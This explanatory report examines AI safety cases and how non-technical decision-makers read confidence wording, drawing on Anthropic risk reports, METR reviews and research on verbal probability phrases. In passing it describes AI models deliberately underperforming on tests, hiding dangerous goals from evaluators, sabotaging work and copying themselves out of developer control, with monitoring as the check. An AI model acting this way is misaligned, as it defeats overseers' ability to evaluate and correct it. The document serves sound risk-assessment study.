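# How executives and regulators understand statements of confidence in AI safety reports

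## What is a safety case, and what must its reader decide?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and offshore platforms. Researchers and AI developers have recently begun to adapt the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A full case can be long and technical, but the person who approves or blocks the system is often an executive or public official without technical training. That person may read only a page of it, or a single sentence that gives the developer's conclusion and how sure the developer is of it. The decision then depends heavily on how they understand the wording.

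Safety cases come from Britain, where the nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Manufacturers elsewhere traditionally showed that a product was safe by following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to question that approach, because following the rules did not push anyone to assess the safety of the whole system. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, because reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

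Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into four parts. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system and with what safeguards. The objectives define what counts as "safe enough". The arguments are the reasons for believing the system meets the objectives, and the evidence, such as test results and expert reviews, supports those reasons. Test results alone are not a safety case, because a safety case must also include an argument that those results show the system is safe enough.

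An older definition, which Feakins and colleagues quote, requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A sound argument can still fail to be comprehensible if the people who must act on it cannot follow it. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", the habit of writing a case to rubber-stamp a decision. It is hard to show whether safety cases make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think they work, but that empirical evidence is scarce.

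Safety cases are a new practice in AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's newly introduced processes. In September 2026 the company had called them "an aspirational north star", in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

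### The cyber misuse example

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, published a template showing how a developer might argue that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm through hacking. No real system stands behind it, but it has the full anatomy. At the top is the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This is the top-level claim, the single conclusion that everything below has to support. (In a complete case for a model it would sit beside similar claims about, say, biological weapons, and the developer would also have to show that several acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total.)

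Nobody can test that claim directly, so the template divides it into two sub-claims, one about conventional cyberattacks and one about novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer claims that the system would not make attackers more capable in any realistic setting, even with its safeguards removed. The developer supports this with concrete scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person without technical expertise uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

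Researchers cannot test a model by having it attack a real power grid, so they use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a target system and recover a hidden string of characters. The claims at the bottom of this branch can be checked directly. For example, one might be that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of these challenges, with the test results as evidence.

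Each step down from the top-level claim adds assumptions. The exercises have to resemble real hacking closely enough that failing them is evidence that the model can't hack real systems. The testers must have drawn out the model's full ability, and the model must not have underperformed on purpose. Goemans and colleagues record reasons a claim might fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, testers under commercial pressure might pick exercises that the model does badly on, or a hostile state might have better training data than the testers had. Two of the template's claims that nothing has been overlooked have no supporting evidence, and the template marks them as assumptions. One concerns the adequacy of the exercises, and the other concerns the ways testers can underestimate a model.

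In the branch on novel attacks, the sub-claim is "The AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". As evidence, the developer offers that it will monitor for new kinds of attack, that it will revise the safety case if one appears, and that it can take the system offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur before monitoring catches it, and that a company has strong incentives not to take its own product offline. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects the evidence to the claim. The wording is also a problem, because a reader who saw only "no risk" would probably not guess that the claim rests on a plan to detect new attacks and shut the system down.

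Goemans and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. They set their threshold in words ("unacceptable") rather than numbers because nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical thresholds for frontier AI, and a number would make the threshold look more rigorous than it is. They also write each claim as simply true, although a real developer would be more confident in some claims than in others.

### Who reads it, and what they see

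*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two audiences for information about how confident the developer is in its safety case. Safety engineers, who work for the developer or an outside auditor, can examine the whole case, check the test results and look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its claims. Executives at a developer or a regulator must decide whether to deploy a model or let it keep running.

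Executives may have little technical background, and Barrett and colleagues point to a wider shortage of expertise in government. When researchers brought together UK regulators from several industries to discuss AI, the shortage of technical staff came up repeatedly.

The usual route of a safety case widens the gap. Buhl and colleagues describe three stages, in which the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and the decision-maker receives it. Sometimes a regulator is both reviewer and decision-maker. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations on risk, and a committee of the board may oversee them. The case usually has to be condensed a good deal by the last stage. Barrett and colleagues mention a "safety-case on a page" and a sentencing statement, in which the evaluator of the case judges the top-level claim and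 gives reasons. They would also add a diagram. Going by these descriptions, an executive typically sees the top-level claim, a brief account of what supports it, and the verdict of someone who has read the rest.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that nobody can make a well-justified decision about whether to deploy a frontier system without sufficient understanding. A decision-maker has to understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be taking rather than an alternative. For any part of this, they may have what the paper calls direct grasp, meaning that they could reconstruct and defend it themselves. Or they may rely on "warranted deference", meaning that they cannot reconstruct the part but know what role it plays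 and have defensible grounds for trusting the people who produced it.

An executive who does not know how the testers ruled out deliberate underperformance by the model can still defer to them responsibly if she knows what would follow from their being wrong and has grounds for relying on their work. The proposal would have her write down each thing she does not understand and whether her decision depends on it. If it does, then under the proposal she has to learn what she is missing, justify deferring to someone else on it, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide. The proposal's developers applied it to a fictional robotics company and designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but they had not yet tried the tests.

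An executive who defers to the technical team on most of the safety case relies almost entirely on what the team tells her, so its choice of words matters a great deal.

### Probability of harm and confidence in the case

When the reader of a safety case asks "How sure are you?", they may be asking about the probability of the harmful event or about confidence in the case, which is how far the evidence and argument can be relied on to support the top-level claim.

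In the 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny all day. Past records show that the sun did not appear 1 in 20 times she forecast it. If her record is a guide to the future, she could more accurately say that it will probably be sunny and that she is 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes her forecasting rather than the weather, and a safety team that wants to state its confidence in a case is looking for an equivalent figure.

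The forecaster analogy helps, but it has limits. Because her forecast is simply "sunny", her 95% confidence in the forecast is also the probability of sun. The two are easier to tell apart if she says "a 10% chance of rain". Ten per cent is then the probability of rain, and how far to trust that figure depends on her instruments, models and record. She can also count how often her past forecasts were right. For a new AI system, such data may not exist or may not apply to conditions after release. Barrett and colleagues found in a trial on a small piece of the cyber case that high numerical confidence was very hard to reach.

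They express a person's belief that the deployed system will be safe as P_dss = f(P_c, P_conf), where P_c is the probability that the system is safe as the claim defines it and P_conf is the confidence in the supporting argument. They do not specify f. An invented example shows why both terms matter. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a severe attack is 1 in 10,000 a year. A reviewer is 95% confident in the argument, but if it is wrong, the chance is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. That is about six times the developer's figure, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong.

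A developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. It can make a very strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk, and accept lower confidence in the argument. Or it can claim only that the probability of losses above a given sum stays below a given percentage, and support that more firmly. A reader therefore learns little from the phrase "highly confident" without knowing which claim it refers to.

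### A sentence to work with

An executive might receive this summary: "We are firmly convinced that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk." The example is invented, but developers do use similar phrases. The second half is the top-level claim of the cyber template and concerns harm. The first half states the authors' conviction, which seems to bear on their confidence in the case. The sentence contains no numbers, and an executive who has only this sentence cannot answer several questions relevant to the decision.

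- Which harm? "Cyber risk" covers an amateur's phishing campaign and a state's attack on critical infrastructure. The template treats these as separate scenarios that need separate evidence.
- How likely is it? The authors rule out "unacceptable" risk, which is compatible with some risk, and give no hint of how much.
- Over what period? In an illustrative case, Buhl and colleagues put the risk per year and require a new safety case once improvements to the model exceed a set allowance. A conclusion that was sound in spring may have lapsed by autumn.
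- On what evidence? The conviction could rest on months of testing by outsiders or on a few internal exercises. Either would fit the sentence.
- What does "unacceptable" mean? Goemans and colleagues treat the threshold as a value judgement that someone else has already made, with the benefits of the system weighed in. The executive may never learn who made that judgement, or may suppose that it is hers to make.

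Definitions could close the last of these gaps. Buhl and colleagues, again as an illustration, define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Barrett and colleagues also want the decision-maker to have a definition that includes a probability and a size of loss. This is in tension with Goemans and colleagues' reason for avoiding numbers, and both sides have a point. A numerical threshold makes clear what the developer is promising, but it doesn't help anyone check whether the promise holds, and a precise figure could easily make the summary seem more authoritative than the tests justify.

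Most of the evidence on how readers interpret statements of confidence comes from experiments outside AI, mainly with members of the public, analysts, accountants, patients and jurors. A patient considering side effects and a regulator considering cyber risk may interpret the same words differently, so it matters who took part in each study and what they were reading about.

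## How do AI developers word their conclusions about risk?

Several AI developers now publish conclusions about the risks of their models. Those from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are the best for studying wording because the company has rated similar risks repeatedly and in similar terms since October 2025.

Anthropic's first report of this kind was a pilot exercise on the model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) assessed "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, and so contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". In the same document, the company also called the model's contribution to catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible" and argued that its models "do not pose a significant risk". In the blog post announcing the document, *Anthropic's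 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote "very low, but not fully negligible". These phrases were presumably all intended to mean the same thing. But a risk that is not "significant" could be a good deal higher than one that is "very low", and someone who reads only one of these statements would not know about the others.

Anthropic put no number on the rating, explaining that it did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to reach a consensus on "a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". That is a fair reason to omit a single figure but a weaker reason to omit all figures, since people who disagree about a precise estimate may still agree on an upper limit, or can publish the spread of their individual estimates.

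The pilot report also contains two statements about confidence, one about two premises of its argument and one about its conclusion. In the summary, directly after the "very low" rating, the authors say they are "moderately confident" that Opus 4 has no consistent dangerous goals and lacks the skill to carry out complex sabotage undetected. In the introduction, they say they are "reasonably confident in our overall assessment". An executive who reads only the summary could easily take "moderately confident" as a comment on the "very low" rating.

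The overall conclusions of this report, Anthropic's later ones, and the outside reviews described below usually use "we believe" and occasionally "reasonably confident". None of them uses "nearly certain" or "firmly convinced", so the invented summary in the previous section, which expresses firm conviction, is more emphatic than these real ones.

Bowman and colleagues said they called the document a risk report because "safety case" might imply that the company had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance, whereas they were only describing the level of risk as they saw it. Unlike the top-level claim of a safety case, "very low" does not by itself mean that the risk is acceptable, so readers have to decide what level of risk they would accept.

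### The same rating for a different model

In February 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on a newer and more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. The *Sabotage Risk Report* rates the risk as "very low but not negligible". It supports this rating with four claims and expresses the strength of each in a different way.

- A model trained by the company's current methods is "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous, consistent goals of its own.
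- The company's tests "found no evidence" of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests.
- Limits on the model's abilities make it "very difficult" for it to take ambitious harmful actions under the existing safeguards.

Only the first and third of these are verbal probability phrases. The second reports the result of a search, so its value depends on how good the search was. The fourth describes how hard something is for the model, which relates to probability only indirectly. Anthropic considers no single claim sufficient to rule out dangerous goals. It concludes from the combined evidence for the first three that the chance of such goals is "very low". After adding its discussion of safeguards, it concludes that the overall risk of catastrophic sabotage is also "very low".

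The same two words therefore describe both the chance that a model has a hidden defect and the chance that a catastrophe follows. The second chance could be much lower, because a model with bad goals might never get the opportunity to act on them, or its developer might catch it. The overall risk also includes harm from a model that misbehaves only in unusual situations, so it is not simply a fraction of the chance of a hidden defect. Readers cannot tell from the wording whether Anthropic thinks the two chances differ by a factor of two or of a thousand.

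Besides grading the risk itself, both reports grade the factors that mitigate each route to catastrophe as "strong", "moderate" or "weak", according to how much each contributes to overall assurance. The grades have an obvious order, so readers can compare the two reports line by line. In the pilot report, monitoring was a strong factor against a model copying itself out of the company's control and a moderate one against a model corrupting decisions inside a major government. In the Opus 4.6 report, those grades fell to moderate and weak respectively. The grade for the company's limited dependence on AI for its safety research also fell from moderate to weak. According to the pilot report, a model that deliberately worked badly was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for an experiment or safeguard; the Opus 4.6 report changed this to "quadruple". In the summary tables, none of the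 grades for monitoring or for the model's lack of harmful inclinations went up.

The overall rating nevertheless stayed at "very low but not negligible". This is not contradictory, because the model was different, other evidence may have improved, and a probability can double and still be very low. But an official who followed only the overall rating from one report to the next would have concluded that nothing had changed.

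### Four ratings side by side

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the company's systems as a whole and rates four threats in one table, which is the closest thing in these documents to a scale. The table below sets each rating beside what the company wrote about likelihood in the body of the report.

| Threat | Overall rating | What Anthropic wrote about likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems | "Very low but not negligible" | Ranges from "very unlikely" to "highly plausible", depending on how capable models are and how closely people supervise them |
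| Automated research and development | "Very low" | No consensus on "a specific likelihood" |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Past attacks were rare; AI could materially increase their likelihood, with much uncertainty |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | The whole sequence of events is "highly unlikely" |

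"Low" presumably ranks above "very low", but it is less clear how "very low but not negligible" compares with plain "very low". If the extra words mean anything, the risk from automated research should be smaller than the risk of sabotage, perhaps small enough to neglect. That would be odd, because automated research is the one threat whose likelihood the company could not agree on, and the one it considers most likely to have globally transformative effects. Alternatively, the two phrases may mean the same grade, worded differently in different chapters. The executive summary does not settle the matter, since it uses "low" for all four threats.

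A second ambiguity is what the rating measures. "Risk" can mean the probability of harm, or that probability multiplied by the amount of harm. Anthropic writes that the stakes in automated research could be a multiple of those in any other threat. Suppose two catastrophes each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, but one would do five times as much harm. Their probabilities should get the same rating, but the expected harm from one is five times that from the other. For automated research, Anthropic rates the "risk of a catastrophe", which sounds like a probability. For known weapons, it rates a "contribution to catastrophic risk", which could be either.

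In the table, only the rating for novel weapons includes a comment on uncertainty. This comment separates the level of risk from confidence in the estimate, as the distinction in the previous section requires. A reader may reasonably infer that the company is surer of the other three ratings, but the body of the report mentions considerable uncertainty about known weapons and no agreed likelihood for automated research.

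The report is clearer on other points. It distinguishes marginal risk, which Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, from absolute risk, which would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. For known weapons and automated research, it states that the rating holds in both senses. It also uses numbers where the authors had something to count or a term to define. For example, it defines a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a catastrophe as a proportional increase of 50% or more. Anthropic had also predicted earlier that effective, publicly known methods of defeating its weapons safeguards would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The report gives no figure for the final rating, where the authors had neither a frequency to measure nor an agreed estimate.

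The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February requires the company to publish an "overall risk assessment" and to analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards. It does not prescribe a set of rating words or probability ranges for these reports. Its most demanding recommendations call for a developer to make a "strong argument" that some harm will not occur, but the policy acknowledges that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment. Internal experts draft each report, and the people who depend on its wording are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision, and the board, which receives the report afterwards.

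By April 2026 Anthropic had added a comparison to its rating. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The comparison gives the direction of the change but not its size. The update separately assesses the risk that the model attempts a harmful action and the risk that an attempt succeeds despite the safeguards, and numbers would let readers combine the two. If the first were 1 in 10 and the second 1 in 100 (again, invented figures), the chance of a successful attempt would be 1 in 1,000, whereas there is no such rule for combining verbal ratings. In August the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

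### How an outside evaluator handled the wording

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about them, has examined several of these conclusions. Its reviews are useful here because METR had to decide what a conclusion meant before it could agree with it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with Anthropic but words the risk inconsistently. The executive summary gives the risk from Opus 4 as "low". Later, METR agrees that the risk is "very low", then describes the report's key conclusion as "low" risk. Since these expert reviewers use both terms without comment, they probably do not regard them as separate grades. But a reader who has just seen Anthropic's rating rise from "very low" to "low" would take the difference seriously.

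METR defined the grades it used for the quality of the argument. In 2025 these were "sufficient", "non-critical" and "critical". A "critical" issue was severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. A "non-critical" grade meant that METR found at least one significant issue but did not believe it would significantly affect that conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Opus 4.6, gives the middle grade almost the same definition but renames it "significant issue(s)". Because the new label sounds like a warning and the old one sounded like a pass, readers who look only at the labels may think that Anthropic's arguments got worse.

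In its March 2026 review of Opus 4.6, METR accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found several sub-claims "weak without more analysis and experimentation" and said the reasoning for the overall conclusion had significant issues. Its verdict was "uncertain" on the claim that the model was "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding its goals. METR added that it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

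METR agreed with the claim that tests "found no evidence" of dangerous goals and judged the reasoning sufficient, although its main disagreement with the whole report was about how sensitive those tests were. Both verdicts can be right, because the testers could have missed something even if they truthfully reported finding nothing. A busy reader is likely to take "found no evidence of dangerous goals" to mean "the model has no dangerous goals", which METR's agreement does not support. METR also complained that Anthropic had never specified what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would count as a sign of dangerous goals, so the reader cannot tell what would have counted as evidence.

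### What stood behind one "very low"

In May 2026 METR published two versions of a review of the February rating for automated research. One reviewed the original text, and the other took expected corrections into account. With both, readers can trace a "very low" rating back to its evidence.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in general because it could not yet do the work of the company's junior researchers. The model did too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be much help. On one suite it scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them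 believed the model met this threshold, and it rated the risk "very low".

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest answer the employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was practically zero. METR observed that the answers to this question were compatible with any level from 0 to 50%. It recommended adding an option closer to "very low", such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)".

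That suggestion is the closest that any of these reports and reviews comes to putting a number on "very low". But the 1% would be the chance that a model could replace a junior researcher, and much more would then have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe. METR was asking for evidence precise enough to support a rating of "very low", but it did not define the rating.

The summary of the survey also counted a missing answer as a negative one, as METR (2026) objected. Five of the sixteen employees had at first chosen a higher option. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been answering an easier or different question, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. However, one of the five never directly answered the question as intended. According to METR, the accurate wording would have been that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up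 and one did not directly answer. Both "none of the participants believed" and "very low" sound considerably more certain than the survey results justify.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model, and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. On the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone, it would likely have disagreed. METR defines agreement as a belief that the claim has strong support "in this report or from other sources", so its "agree" endorses the conclusion without endorsing the case for it. A one-line summary such as "independent reviewers agree that the risk is very low" would be true, and would leave out the finding that the developer had not shown it. (Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review. It made no redactions.)

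### Capability labels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind often report whether a model has reached a defined level of dangerous capability. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it also published a system card, a document describing the product's tests and safeguards. In it, OpenAI said it would treat the agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for "High", and described the decision as precautionary.

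Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" and earlier alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches them. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one kind of help with cyberattacks, but not the critical level.

These labels have the advantage over "very low" of being defined, but the definitions describe what a model could do, not how probable harm is once safeguards are in place. A model can have "High" capability and pose a "very low" risk, so an executive can't tell which product is safer by comparing one company's "High" with another's "very low". "Treated as High" describes a decision about safeguards made under uncertainty. OpenAI also uses "cannot rule out", which means only that the probability is above zero and might refer to a chance of 1% or of 60%.

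### What the rules require

Neither the European Union's code of practice nor California's law on frontier AI requires developers to define such words. The code, which the European Commission published in July 2025 and which developers may choose to sign, calls for estimates of both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk, but these can be in words or numbers. Its examples include a risk score of "moderate" or "critical", and a probability of "unlikely" paired with an impact of "high". The code attaches no percentages to these terms, so a developer could follow the examples exactly and still leave readers to guess what "unlikely" means.

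California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law gives no number for likelihood and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer could face legal consequences for publishing a rating with no basis.

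Developers' risk ratings do not necessarily use the numerical thresholds for harm set in law. In its February report, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, and addresses statutory definitions like California's in separate documents. An incident that killed 60 people could meet the legal definition but fall well short of Anthropic's. A state official who reads that catastrophic risk is "very low" therefore has to check which harms the rating covers before interpreting it.

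## What numbers do readers attach to phrases such as "nearly certain" and "unlikely"?

If a developer writes that a serious cyberattack is "unlikely" without defining the word, each reader has to decide what it means. Psychologists have been asking people to interpret such phrases since at least the 1960s, usually as percentages. On average, people put "unlikely" a little below 20% and "likely" a little above 70%. Individual answers vary widely around those averages, so an executive reading a safety report may have a very different number in mind.

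Most participants in these studies were students, patients, medical staff or members of the public, and the phrases described topics such as symptoms, side effects and hotel bookings, so the average numbers may differ when the subject is an AI catastrophe. Readers would probably still disagree with one another, because studies have found this disagreement in so many groups. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) cites studies that found it among army personnel, children and experts working in their own fields.

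### How researchers measure a phrase

Researchers most often show people a phrase and ask for a single number. This is quick and makes it easy to compare large groups. But someone who thinks "unlikely" covers anything from 5% to 30% has to pick one value, so the researcher doesn't learn the range.

Researchers can also give people a probability and ask for a phrase, which is the developer's task rather than the executive's. People's vocabularies differ widely. Budescu and Wallsten describe an experiment in which 20 people described 11 probabilities, displayed as wheels of chance, using 111 different phrases in total. In another, 21 people each chose eight phrases from a list of 64 to express how confident they were in a statement, and added them to three fixed ones. Only eight phrases appeared in more than five people's vocabularies. Two engineers who agree on the probability of an attack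 may therefore describe it differently.

A third method is to ask each person for the lowest and highest probabilities that a phrase could stand for, which shows how vague the phrase is to that person. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) asked for these bounds in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*. The median range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible".

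The choice of method does not seem to explain the disagreement. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz tested 18 phrases in three ways. They asked people for a single number for each phrase, for an acceptable range, and for the phrases that would suit each multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%. The three methods gave closely matching results, and people differed widely in all of them.

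### A worked membership function

Lower and upper bounds don't show which probabilities between them fit a phrase best. A reader may accept "unlikely" for anything from 5% to 45% but think 15% a perfect fit and 45% a stretch. Wallsten and colleagues represented these differences with a membership function, a curve that shows how well each probability fits a phrase in one person's judgement, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). To find the scores, they showed people pairs of probabilities and asked which one fit the phrase better, and by how much. A follow-up in 1987 found that people can rate each probability directly, which gives nearly the same curve with less effort.

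Here are invented ratings of "unlikely" by two readers.

| Probability | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A's score | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reader B's score | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

If a researcher asked for a single number, A would probably answer 15% and B 5%, because those are their best fits. Another way to summarise a curve is to average the probabilities, weighting each probability p by its score m(p): W = Σ p × m(p) ÷ Σ m(p). For A this is (2.5 + 15 + 15 + 10.5 + 4.5) ÷ 2.5, or 19%. For B it is 12.5%. The spread is the square root of the weighted average of the squared distances from W. For A that is √112, or about 11 percentage points.

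A's score of 0.6 for 25% means that "unlikely" describes a 25% chance fairly well, not that A sees a 60% chance that 25% is the right figure. The scores are not probabilities, so they need not add up to 1.

If the developer meant a 25% chance of an attack, A would consider "unlikely" a fair description, while B would feel misled. Real readers also differ in this way. In one of their own experiments, Budescu and Wallsten found that 67% of the curves for "unlikely" rose to a peak and then fell, like A's, and 25% fell steadily from the lowest probabilities, like B's.

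*A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) reports that the curves also successfully predicted how people chose between lotteries when words described the chance of winning. This suggests that the scores measure something about how people understand the phrases, not just how they fill in questionnaires.

### What the reviews found

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies, mainly of students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies. The exception was "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people. "Certain" averaged 95% and "impossible" 1%. They also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale,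 so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" should mean about 85%.

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018 and kept the 35 phrases that at least four of them had tested. Eighteen studies had tested "likely" and seven "almost certain". About half of the studies used students as participants, two used auditors, and only one used patients. The average probability that participants gave ranged from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". Because nobody can answer below 0%, a few high answers are enough to raise the average for "impossible".

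Vogel and colleagues found statistically significant differences between studies for 29 of the 35 phrases, and they regard this as a major limitation of their averages. The 35 phrases do not include "nearly certain" or any risk rating such as "very low". The results therefore apply more directly to a claim that a model is "very unlikely" to hide its goals than to the overall ratings in Anthropic's reports.

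*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies of people without medical expertise. The studies covered 145 English terms, but 100 of those terms appeared in only one study. The pooled average for "unlikely" was 18%, but individual answers ranged from 0% to 85%. For "very likely", the average was 84% and answers ranged from 20% to 100%. These extremes call for some caution because only four studies reported them, and one careless participant can set either end of a range.

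Verbal probability terms can still look quite consistent if one selects only the best of them. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024), a review, identifies five that both laypeople and healthcare professionals read consistently: "very likely", "likely" (or "probable"), "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". It is surprising that "possible" is included, because Mosteller and Youtz singled it out as the exception.

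### Dutch phrases, and whether statisticians agree

Most of these studies were small. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (Willems, Albers and Smeets, 2019) was much larger, surveying 881 native Dutch speakers about 29 phrases common in news headlines. Participants read each phrase in an everyday sentence, such as one about a hotel being fully booked, and moved a slider to the probability they thought it meant. The researchers chose situations about which people would have no strong expectations.

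For most phrases, the answers spanned 30 to 40 percentage points, and for some they spanned more. Readings of the Dutch word for "probable" ran from 40% to 95%. People agreed much more on "always", "never", "certain" and "impossible", where the answers spanned only about 15 points.

Of the participants, 226 said that they were statisticians or did statistical analyses at least monthly. For every phrase, their average was within four points of the average for the other 655, and they also disagreed a great deal among themselves. An executive therefore can't assume that the members of a technical team all mean the same thing by "likely" just because they work with probabilities every day. The sample was not representative, because the researchers recruited the other participants through Twitter and most of them were highly educated. Willems and colleagues expect that a more varied group would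 have disagreed even more.

Some evidence suggests that people who share a profession interpret these phrases more similarly. Budescu and Wallsten mention one study in which doctors agreed with one another more than parents of young children did, and another in which internists and surgeons read phrases about symptoms similarly. But an AI engineer and a government official do not share a profession.

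The Dutch survey also shows that the readings of seemingly opposite phrases often don't add up to 100%. On average, respondents read "likely" as 75% and "unlikely" as 16%, a total of 91%. English speakers in a 1967 study by Lichtenstein and Newman gave 72% and 18%, a total of 90%. So if a developer writes that a safeguard is "likely" to hold, the average Dutch reading implies a 25% chance that it fails, compared with 16% if the developer writes that failure is "unlikely". "Very likely" and "very unlikely" came closer to being opposites, with a total of 97%.

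"Possible" and "impossible" were much less symmetric. Nearly everyone put "impossible" close to 0%, but readings of "possible" ranged from about 20% to 70%. Willems and colleagues attribute this spread to two meanings that Mosteller and Youtz had noticed. Some people take "possible" literally, so that it fits any probability, and others take it to describe something that rarely happens. An average of about 40% can hide the difference between these groups. OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" may well be read in the same two ways.

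### Central readings and spread

The table below lists the results for phrases that safety reports use or might use. The second and third columns come from Andreadis and colleagues, and the fourth from *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*.

| Phrase | Average in health studies | Lowest and highest study averages | Clinical review, central value and range | Spread between individual readers |
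|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly or almost certain | – | – | – | 70–100% for "almost always" (Dutch) |
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 90% (80–95%) | 20–100%, all answers |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | 70% (60–80%) | 55–85%, middle half of answers |
| Possible | 43% | 37–62% | 40% (30–60%) | 20–70% (Dutch) |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 20% (10–30%) | 0–85%, all answers |
| Very unlikely | – | – | 10% (5–15%) | – |

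"Almost certain" should fall between "very likely" and "certain", so a reasonable guess for its typical reading is somewhere from 85% to 95%. "Nearly certain" presumably means much the same. Readers' estimates for such phrases differ by fewer percentage points than their estimates for phrases in the middle of the scale, but even a small difference can matter to a safety official, who cares about the chance of failure. If one reader takes "nearly certain that the safeguards will hold" to mean 90% and another takes it to mean 99%, they are only nine points apart, but the first thinks failure is ten times as likely.

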